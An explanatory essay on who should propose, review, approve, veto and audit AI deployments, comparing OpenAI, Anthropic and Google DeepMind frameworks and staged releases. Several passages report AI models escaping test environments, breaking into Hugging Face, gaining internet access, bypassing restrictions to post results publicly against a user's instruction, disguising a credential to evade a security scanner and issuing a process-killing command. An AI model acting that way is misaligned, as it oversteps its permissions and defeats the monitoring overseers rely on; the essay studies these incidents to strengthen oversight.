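On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA against launching Challenger the next morning because cold weather might stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. NASA officials disputed the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. A seal failed, as the engineers had warned it might, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. The engineers could not stop the launch or take their objections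 to the NASA officials who made the final decision. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that those officials had not known about the objections.

### Five roles

An organisation that wants to be able to refuse a system needs people to propose it, review it, approve it, veto it where necessary, and check afterwards what happened. One person can sometimes do two of these jobs, but some combinations undermine the organisation's ability to refuse.

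At the benefits agency, the head of the fraud team proposes the agent. Her team would get the credit for the £1 million a year that the original agent would save, while the £240,000 that honest claimants would lose appears in nobody's budget. She is therefore a poor judge of the agent, but she is a useful advocate because nobody else has much reason to work out what refusing it would cost. If no one has to propose a system, it can come into use without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a vendor might add automatic suspensions in a software update, and payments would stop before anyone had considered the change.

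The reviewer tests the proposer's claims. Without a reviewer, the person who approves the agent hears only the case for it. A reviewer who works for the head of fraud may find the problems but understate them, since she sets his deadlines and writes his appraisal. If he discovers that caseworkers catch only 40% of wrongful flags, he might recommend "further training" when he should recommend refusal.

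There is a good argument for keeping reviewers close to the product, though. Engineers can fix a problem more easily if they hear about it early. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish newspaper report, describes how OpenAI put its safety department under a vice president of research and safety after the department's head, Johannes Heidecke, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the change would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. An organisation can get this benefit and keep its reviews independent if the people who build safeguards work with the product team but those who judge the safeguards do not.

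The approver takes personal responsibility for the risk that remains. If nobody has this job, a dozen people can each sign a form believing that someone else made the decision. The head of the product team is almost as bad a choice, because that person has much to lose by refusing and little to lose by approving. The agency's director is a better choice, because the director is responsible for wrongly stopped payments as well as fraud.

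A veto holder can stop a deployment but cannot approve one. Gates need a veto holder to enforce them, because an approver may be tempted to weigh them against the benefits. But a veto holder may refuse too often, as critics say of drug regulators. The agency can limit this by restricting the veto to a few stated grounds, requiring written reasons, and letting a higher body publicly overturn a refusal. The arrangement doesn't work if the head of fraud can replace the veto holder.

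The last job is to check whether people kept to the terms of the approval and whether their predictions were right. Without this check, the agency could set a limit of 40 households a year and never learn that 120 had lost payments. At Anthropic, a routine check of the live system could have revealed that the biological weapons filters were off for contractors. Auditors who answer to the product team have to report on their own manager's mistakes, so they should answer to the board or an equivalent body instead.

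### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI separates the reviewers from the approver but lets the approver choose the reviewers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, sets out the procedure for models that might cause severe harm:

1. Staff test the model and send a report on its capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel inside the company.
2. The group judges whether the model has reached a "High" threshold, at which it significantly increases an existing danger, or a "Critical" one, at which it could create a new kind of danger.
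3. If it has, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works, and what risk remains.
4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more tests, or finds the safeguards insufficient and suggests changes.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

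The Safety Advisory Group can only advise on a release. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and can act without the group. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it can't block a decision by failing to finish its work. Review panels do pose that danger, but a deadline would also address it. If the group had to answer within two weeks, and the board were told about every launch that went ahead without an answer, the company could still move quickly but would have a reason to wait for the group's answer.

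The group has the final say only on whether the framework covers a model in unclear cases. This authority matters because reviewers can't object to a model that nobody submits to them.

The Safety and Security Committee has more power. In 2024, OpenAI made it an independent board committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns (*Update on safety and security practices*). When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On paper, the committee can veto a release and does not answer to the chief executive.

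The usefulness of that veto depends on what the committee knows. The framework's first version, from December 2023, had the Safety Advisory Group send its reports to the leadership and the board at the same time. The second version gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports. Directors who have to ask for a report may miss a dissent unless they already suspect that something is wrong. The company's leadership also briefs the committee on the safety tests for major releases, so the committee may hear about a dispute mainly from the people who want to launch.

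In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's first version, Mowshowitz welcomed the board's explicit right to overrule a decision because it gave directors an option short of firing the chief executive. OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman a month earlier, in November 2023, and took him back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Directors are more likely to use a power to delay one model than one that might destroy the company.

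### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI says its *Preparedness Framework* is out of date. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026. It had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and during testing another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

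OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by early December, although it said in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before it had a model at the Critical level. In November 2026 it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Both meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to the company's safety documentation, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI has added many safeguards since the summer, so the release may have been justified, but outsiders have to judge it against decision rules that the company wrote for less dangerous models.

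OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes the company's newer practice. A model now needs a safety review to move from research to use by staff and then to use by the public. The company adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every covered deployment. The word "may" could be loose drafting, or it could mean that some reviews now happen without the group. The rewritten framework should make clear which is true, because an adviser the company can choose not to consult is weaker than one it must consult but can overrule.

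A veto over releases would also not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the model escaped before anyone proposed to release it. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The framework lets OpenAI review a model during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk, but a forecast that misses the risk won't prompt a review. The company has since made monitoring compulsory during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for models at least as capable as Sol. Monitoring these models therefore doesn't depend on someone first recognising that they are dangerous. It adds about 20% to the computing power required. Constantin reports that the system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

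### How Anthropic decides

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy relies mainly on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months to assess its models and explain why it is going ahead with them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, write that under the February 2026 rewrite of the policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, staff can report violations anonymously, and an outside party checks once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

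The chief executive and the officer have traditionally decided together. Under version 2, they made the final determination about a model's capabilities and safeguards and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. His seniority made him hard to ignore, but he was also judging models he had helped create.

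The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders who can appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the Trust's members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and that the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October 2026. The Trust also advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk. Its control over a particular release is mostly indirect. It can choose directors who would restrain or replace the chief executive, but that takes time, and a launch may be days away.

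The Trust has a more direct say when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on *marginal risk*, meaning the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already create. In that case, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Requiring a second approval here is sensible, because almost any release looks harmless to a company that expects its competitors to do the same. But the requirement depends on the argument Anthropic uses, not on how dangerous the model is. If executives wrongly conclude that a model's total risk is low, they don't need the marginal argument, so the requirement doesn't apply.

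Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also require board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability. They consider this relatively easy, and it would close the gap. But it would add little if the directors saw only a summary from the executives who wanted to deploy the model.

Anthropic has since strengthened the Trust's access to independent advice. Under version 3.0, Anthropic needed an outside review of a Risk Report only if the model was extremely capable and the company had heavily redacted the report. Williams and Freund objected that Anthropic would in effect be "grading its own homework". In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the right to request an external review, approve the company's choice of reviewers, and receive regular briefings.

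Staff are another check at both companies. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with employees who have regular clearance, and OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. An engineer who knows that a filter is off can only contradict a report that assumes it is on if she is able to read the report.

### Google DeepMind and the power to block

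Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which it has since revised, a model that reached a critical level of capability could go on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" found its safety case adequate. A committee could therefore block a release, not just advise against it. But the framework listed three councils, joined by "and/or", as examples of bodies that might approve the company's response to a dangerous capability. An outsider could not tell whose agreement the company needed, or whether a team that one council had turned down could try another.

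The three companies distribute power roughly as follows:

| Company | Who can block a release | Who advises or checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate; the board and its Safety and Security Committee | The Safety Advisory Group; outside experts, if OpenAI asks them |
| Anthropic | The chief executive; the board; the Trust, if the case for going ahead uses marginal risk | The Responsible Scaling Officer; the Trust in other cases; external reviewers |
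| Google DeepMind | The governance body that judges the safety case | The staff who prepare the safety case |

When a chief executive makes the final decision, the public knows whom to blame, and one person can act within hours if a model starts doing harm. This arrangement can lead to a refusal, as it did when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But the chief executive also has to raise money and keep up with rivals. The specialists who understand a danger best mostly advise, while the directors who could overrule the chief executive meet occasionally and depend on the company for information. An objection is most likely to succeed if the specialists can take it straight to the directors.

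### How the published frameworks score

These three are among the better documented companies. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks and what it will do about them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

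Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because its framework used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Many frameworks also left it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

The companies scored especially poorly on independent oversight. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, while Microsoft, Cohere and Abu Dhabi's G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar job without much detail.

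Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. For governance it would score 75%, against a median of 20%, a wider gap than for identifying, analysing or treating risks. Low scores in those areas are partly excusable because nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers of advanced AI, but appointing an auditor requires no scientific advance.

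The scores measure documents, however, so a company can score well with a policy it ignores. Anthropic had the best score during a period when some of its filters were off. A careful company with a short document would score badly. The scoring also depends more on whether a commitment is present than on how good it is, and it involves judgement. SaferAI's researchers helped write the standard they applied, since the criteria follow the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues. For these reasons, the zeros on internal audit are more informative than the overall figure of 18%, which would change with different weights.

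Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. The rewrite introduced Risk Reports but dropped the company's commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. In May 2026, OpenAI published an additional document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The framework gives a severity but no maximum probability, so this is still not a risk tolerance as Campos and colleagues define one.

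### Laws and outside auditors

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues report that the framework must cover internal deployment and that a company can be liable for up to $1 million per violation, although it remains unclear what counts as one. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Large developers must have an anonymous reporting channel, with reports going to directors at least quarterly, so an engineer can raise a concern without going through her managers. SB 53 doesn't let the state block a release, and $1 million is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

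Fining a company for breaking its own promises gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI now each have one document for their own safety policy and another for legal compliance. OpenAI says its older framework is the foundation for its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer one applies relevant parts of it to legal requirements. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has accused Anthropic of creating a weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists the charge and Dario Amodei's reply, in which he cited SB 53 and other costly choices as evidence of the company's good faith. A regulator can enforce only what is in the legal document, even if Amodei's record is as good as he claims. Keeping two documents can be reasonable if the voluntary one goes further, since companies might otherwise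 stop making ambitious promises.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about roles. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. That last role is the auditor's, which most frameworks in the SaferAI study neglected. Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds no one qualified. In its governance framework, which is also its public summary for the Code, OpenAI states only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from external experts.

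Besides fining companies, the European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market, a power it has had under the AI Act since August 2026. This gives an outside body a veto over deployment, although the Commission would normally use it after a model's release, and only in the EU.

The American government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) and named the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who should apply them.

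An auditor may also be reluctant to offend the company that pays it. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress responded by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and by putting independent directors in charge of hiring auditors. The AI companies could adopt both rules. Anthropic has partly done so by letting the Trust approve external reviewers.

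Assessors who work inside an AI laboratory can see more than auditors who read finished reports. They may notice that engineers have dropped a test, or hear an objection before someone edits it out of the report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. It pays them, gives them wide access, and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the operators. An assessor who enters a laboratory at its invitation lacks that protection if the company can decide what she sees, what she may publish and when she has to leave. At a minimum, she needs the right to tell the board and a regulator what she has found without first asking the people she is assessing.

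### An arrangement for the benefits agency

The agency is far smaller than OpenAI and didn't build the agent, but it can fill the same roles with people it already has:

| Role | Who does it | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Head of the fraud team | The director |
| Reviewer | A statistician from outside the fraud team | The head of statistics |
| Approver | The director | The agency's board |
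| Veto holder | Head of appeals | The agency's board, on this matter |
| Auditor | Internal audit, with an outside specialist | The agency's board |

Suppose the head of fraud asks to remove the caseworkers' check on the rebuilt agent. The statistician reports that the 3,000 clean trials can't show that the agent would stay within the limit of 40 households a year. The head of appeals vetoes the change. The head of fraud can pay for more trials, ask to use the agent on fewer claims, or ask the board to overturn the veto in writing, but she can't get the limit relaxed by persuading the director informally.

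The head of appeals is a good person to hold a veto because her office hears from claimants whose payments were wrongly stopped. But she might also refuse a good system to keep her workload down, so her veto should cover only the agency's few pass-or-fail requirements, such as the limit on wrongly stopped payments. If she thinks the agent is poor value, she can tell the director like anyone else.

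More people should be able to switch the agent off than can switch it on. If the agent saves £1 million a year, pausing it for a day costs about £2,700. A faulty update that suspended 20,000 households could cost £12 million. If a day's pause would prevent that loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 1 in 4,400. A shift manager who sees fifty suspensions in an hour, all affecting people with the same employer, should be able to stop the agent first and explain afterwards. Restarting it should need the director's approval.

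The contract with the vendor has to give the agency the right to run its own tests, keep the agent's records, refuse updates, and stop using the agent without paying for the remaining years. The vendor can supply evidence but shouldn't act as the reviewer, since it loses the sale if the answer is no.

Claimants also need a say, because they bear the errors and know things that officials don't. A claimant might point out, for example, that the letter announcing a suspension usually arrives after the rent is due. The agency could set up a panel of twelve claimants, but a random selection would probably miss the people it most needs to hear from. If the original agent wrongly suspended 400 of 100,000 claimants in a year, a random panel would have about a 5% chance of including any of them. The agency should deliberately recruit some claimants who were wrongly suspended, and pay the panel for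 its time.

The panel's powers are harder to settle. If it can only comment, officials may ignore it. If it can veto any system, twelve unelected people could block a tool that protects public money and spares other honest claimants from investigation. A reasonable compromise would let the panel see the proposal and test results before the director decides, send the proposal back once, and require a published answer to its objections. The panel could also choose the outside audit specialist from a shortlist, which would give the people at risk some control over who checks the agency's figures.

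Six months later, the auditors should count how many honest households have lost payments. Counting only successful appeals would give too low a figure, because some people give up or never understand that they can appeal. The auditors should also reopen a random sample of unchallenged suspensions, and send the results to the board, the panel and the director at the same time.

A town council with thirty employees can't fill five separate jobs. It could borrow a reviewer from a neighbouring council and share an auditor with several others. The reviewer can also hold the veto, since both jobs require independence from the proposer. But the person who wants the system should never approve it, and whoever approved it shouldn't be the only one to check how it turned out.

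## Approving a system in stages

The benefits agency's 3,000 clean trials can justify dropping the caseworkers' check on 40,000 claims, but not on all 100,000. The trials suggest an error rate of no more than about 0.1%, so on 40,000 claims the rebuilt agent should wrongly stop at most 40 payments a year, which is the agency's limit. If auditors then examine 4,500 of its live decisions and find no wrongful flags, the agency will have the 7,500 clean cases it needs to let the agent take on the other 60,000 claims. If the auditors do find wrongful flags, caseworkers can resume their checks before the agent's role is expanded.

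To approve a system in stages, an organisation allows a limited use first and specifies what evidence would justify a wider one. Some faults appear only in real use, and they do less harm in a small deployment. But an early stage without problems is only weak evidence that rare failures won't occur. During each stage, users also come to depend on the system and managers promise results, which makes stopping harder, so the organisation should decide before the stage begins what would make it stop.

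| Stage | New danger | Evidence from the stage before | Reason to stop or step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a larger model | The model gains abilities its makers did not expect | Smaller training runs | The model gets out of its test environment, or nobody can explain an alarm |
| Internal deployment | The model reaches real code, data and accounts | Tests in sealed environments | The model works round a restriction |
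| A few outside users | People the developer doesn't employ may misuse or leak access | Records of staff use | A user breaks the terms or loses control of an account |
| General release | Determined attackers, and failures too rare to have appeared earlier | Early users' reports, and paid attempts to defeat the safeguards | Someone finds a dependable way past the safeguards |
| More access and autonomy | Mistakes take effect before anyone sees them | Records of how often people corrected the system | Corrections or complaints exceed a set rate |

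### Training a larger model

Training itself requires a decision, because a modern model runs code and uses software tools while it learns. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 showed that a model can harm another company before anyone has approved it for use. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

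OpenAI applied that idea in August, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it strengthened its research computers and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. In the meantime, it ran smaller training jobs to see how the models behaved, check that the safeguards worked, and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted other jobs as each met the new security standard, giving priority to safety research.

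Smaller runs can provide good evidence about safeguards. If a monitor fails to catch a small model cheating on its training tasks, nobody should trust it to catch a larger one. Smaller runs provide weaker evidence about behaviour, because a larger model may try things that no smaller one attempts. A developer can partly make up for this by increasing the size of its runs gradually and predicting the results of each run beforehand. If the predictions fail at a modest size, the developer has little reason to trust them at the largest size.

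OpenAI also set a rule for stopping. Its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a restrictive default, but it would be stronger if the pause were automatic, because research staff may be reluctant to interrupt an expensive run.

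The company soon needed to stop again. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how a research model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control is part of the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own.

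Outsiders had trouble judging the August hold. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that some people online suspected marketing, or an excuse for a training run that was going badly. Investors were already disappointed with OpenAI's revenue growth. The suspicion is hard to refute because a company can publish the same announcement whether it stops out of caution or because of poor results. OpenAI named the kinds of evidence it wanted before proceeding but did not say what results would be good enough. If it had, outsiders could at least have compared its later decision with that standard.

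### Why internal deployment needs its own approval

In its November 2026 account of managing risk, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and relies on different protections in each. It is least sure of the model's alignment during research, so it depends mainly on monitoring and on sealed environments with no live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. Once employees use a model for practical work, they may connect it to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems. Because the model is no longer sealed off, safety then depends much more on whether it behaves well and whether a monitor can intervene.

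The tests that justified the research stage can't justify staff use by themselves. If the model had no internet access during those tests, they can't show whether it would use the internet responsibly.

Employees are also a source of risk. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the protections of public models. A malicious employee, or an intruder using an employee's account, could get far more from such a version than the public could from a chatbot. Laboratories also increasingly use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code. A model that slightly distorted an experiment or hid an unfavorable result could mislead the people deciding whether its successor is safe, and they would find this very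 hard to notice.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company approved for internal use too early and then halted. The general-purpose model, which a few employees could use, was able to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In one task, its user told it to post results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them to a public GitHub page. Earlier models had given up when they met the restrictions on outside access, but this one spent an hour finding a way past them and posted the results publicly. In another task, it disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour.

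OpenAI withdrew employees' access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access for employees and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

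The halt was a good decision, since OpenAI gave up a popular research tool that no law required it to withdraw. The evidence for restarting was weaker, because the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, and tests built from known failures are best at catching those same failures. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on its machine, which timed out before it ran. "Low severity" is a fair description if nothing important was running there, but if OpenAI graded it low because the command happened to fail, the grade reflects luck more than the safeguards. Given this evidence, it was reasonable to allow limited access under continued monitoring, but not wider access.

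The law adds little pressure at this stage. According to Transformer, California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, usually every quarter, to a state office where one scientific adviser reads the reports. The public doesn't see them, and the law sets no minimum standard for the safety measures they describe. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own plan. Transformer also points out that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub episode at least ten weeks after it happened.

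Independent assessors have begun to examine internal use directly. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six working inside the company for four months. The team will investigate, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use and whether their reasoning would have revealed this. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they don't get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI may also ask for confidential information to be redacted, though not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

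An internal approval should name the model version, the employees who may use it, the systems it may reach and the date the approval expires. At the benefits agency, this stage would be a one-month trial in which caseworkers see the agent's proposals on live claims but decide every case themselves. The agency would learn how the agent handles this year's claims, and no claimant would lose money because of the agent. If the agent opened a file outside its assigned claims, the director should end the trial even if every proposal had been correct.

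### Claude Mythos, from selected partners to the public

Anthropic's Claude Mythos models went through almost every stage in public view, including an unplanned step back.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners and withholds it from everyone else |
| 2 June | It extends access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
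| 9 June | It releases Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, and gives partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted |
| 12 June | The US government restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off for all customers |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A leaked draft quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* warned of models that could exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond. The same ability lets defenders find the flaws first, so Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain widely used software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*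 lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, to whom the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, the software developer Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction, partly because the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

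According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company then chose new partners by how much damage an attack on them would do. For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also required each new partner to meet its security standards.

This left most defenders out. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need such tools, and it had admitted about 200. An excluded supplier of hospital software had to defend against the same attackers using a weaker model, while some of the world's richest companies got a head start. The restriction was still defensible for a few months, because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is protected. It became harder to defend as time passed. By June,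 the partners had found more flaws than people could verify and repair, so finding them was no longer the slow part of the work. Anthropic also expected other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

The partner stage provided little evidence about misuse by strangers, because partners such as Apple's security engineers had no reason to trick the model into attacking a power station. For the June release, Anthropic therefore relied on separate tests of new *classifiers*, AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that would defeat the safeguards across many different requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours.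 The UK's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

The timing of the release is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had written a week earlier. On 2 June it said that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for general access and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On 9 June it described its safeguards as robust enough. The last tests may have finished in between, or the first statement may have been too pessimistic. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right because there is no published pass mark.

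The classifiers also inconvenienced ordinary users. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, but those sessions could be concentrated among a few people. A biologist would get the older model for most questions about her own field, while a novelist might never notice the classifiers. Anthropic accepted this to release the model sooner, which was still better for most users than waiting until the classifiers could tell a vaccine researcher from a terrorist. It planned to give selected biology researchers a version without those restrictions.

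Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals, wherever they were. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to get past the safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

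Anthropic could take this step back because the models ran on computers it controlled or could shut off. But the order was a poor example of a trigger, because customers lost a working tool without notice and neither they nor the company knew what result would bring it back. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, later said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests, which engineers could not test for.

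The return was more carefully staged. The government first restored Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, because only selected defenders could use it. Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks the requests at issue but also rejects harmless programming tasks more often, as The Decoder reports. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the industry has no shared standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are working on one with the Glasswing partners. A useful standard would separate a trick that gets one forbidden answer after days of effort from one that anybody can copy and use for a whole attack. The first might call for a better filter within a week, while the second might call for switching the model off the same day.

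### An earlier staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI released only a small version at first, for fear that people would use the full model for propaganda and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Many people remember this as a false alarm. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that two students matched the model's performance within months, and suggests that the warning worked as marketing. Miles Brundage, who later led OpenAI's policy research, defends the caution in Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*, arguing that the company released the model incrementally and shared what it learned at each step, much as it does now.

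Brundage has the better argument about the decision, because OpenAI had to make it before knowing how people would use the model. The fact that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless doesn't show that a few months' delay was unreasonable. But OpenAI was publishing the model's weights, so it could delay the next stage but couldn't reverse an earlier one. Because students had made their own copy, the delay would also soon have stopped protecting anyone.

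### Permits for driverless cars

In California, regulators independent of the companies have approved driverless cars in stages for years. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

Testing could not realistically establish beforehand that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The state therefore has to allow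 some driving by cars that have not been proved safe, and limit how much harm they can do in the meantime.

Regulators can seek to limit a system soon after approving its expansion, as they did with Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, despite the fire department's complaints that the cars obstructed its crews. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. At the DMV's request, Cruise halved its fleet to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

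On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing. It left in place the permit for testing with a safety driver, which returned the company to the first stage.

The DMV found that the cars were unsafe for public operation and accused Cruise of misrepresenting their safety. The DMV said Cruise had first shown it footage that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Regulators can rely on early stages only if companies report honestly what happened in them. An organisation that hides a failure should therefore lose its permission to expand, even if the failure was minor.

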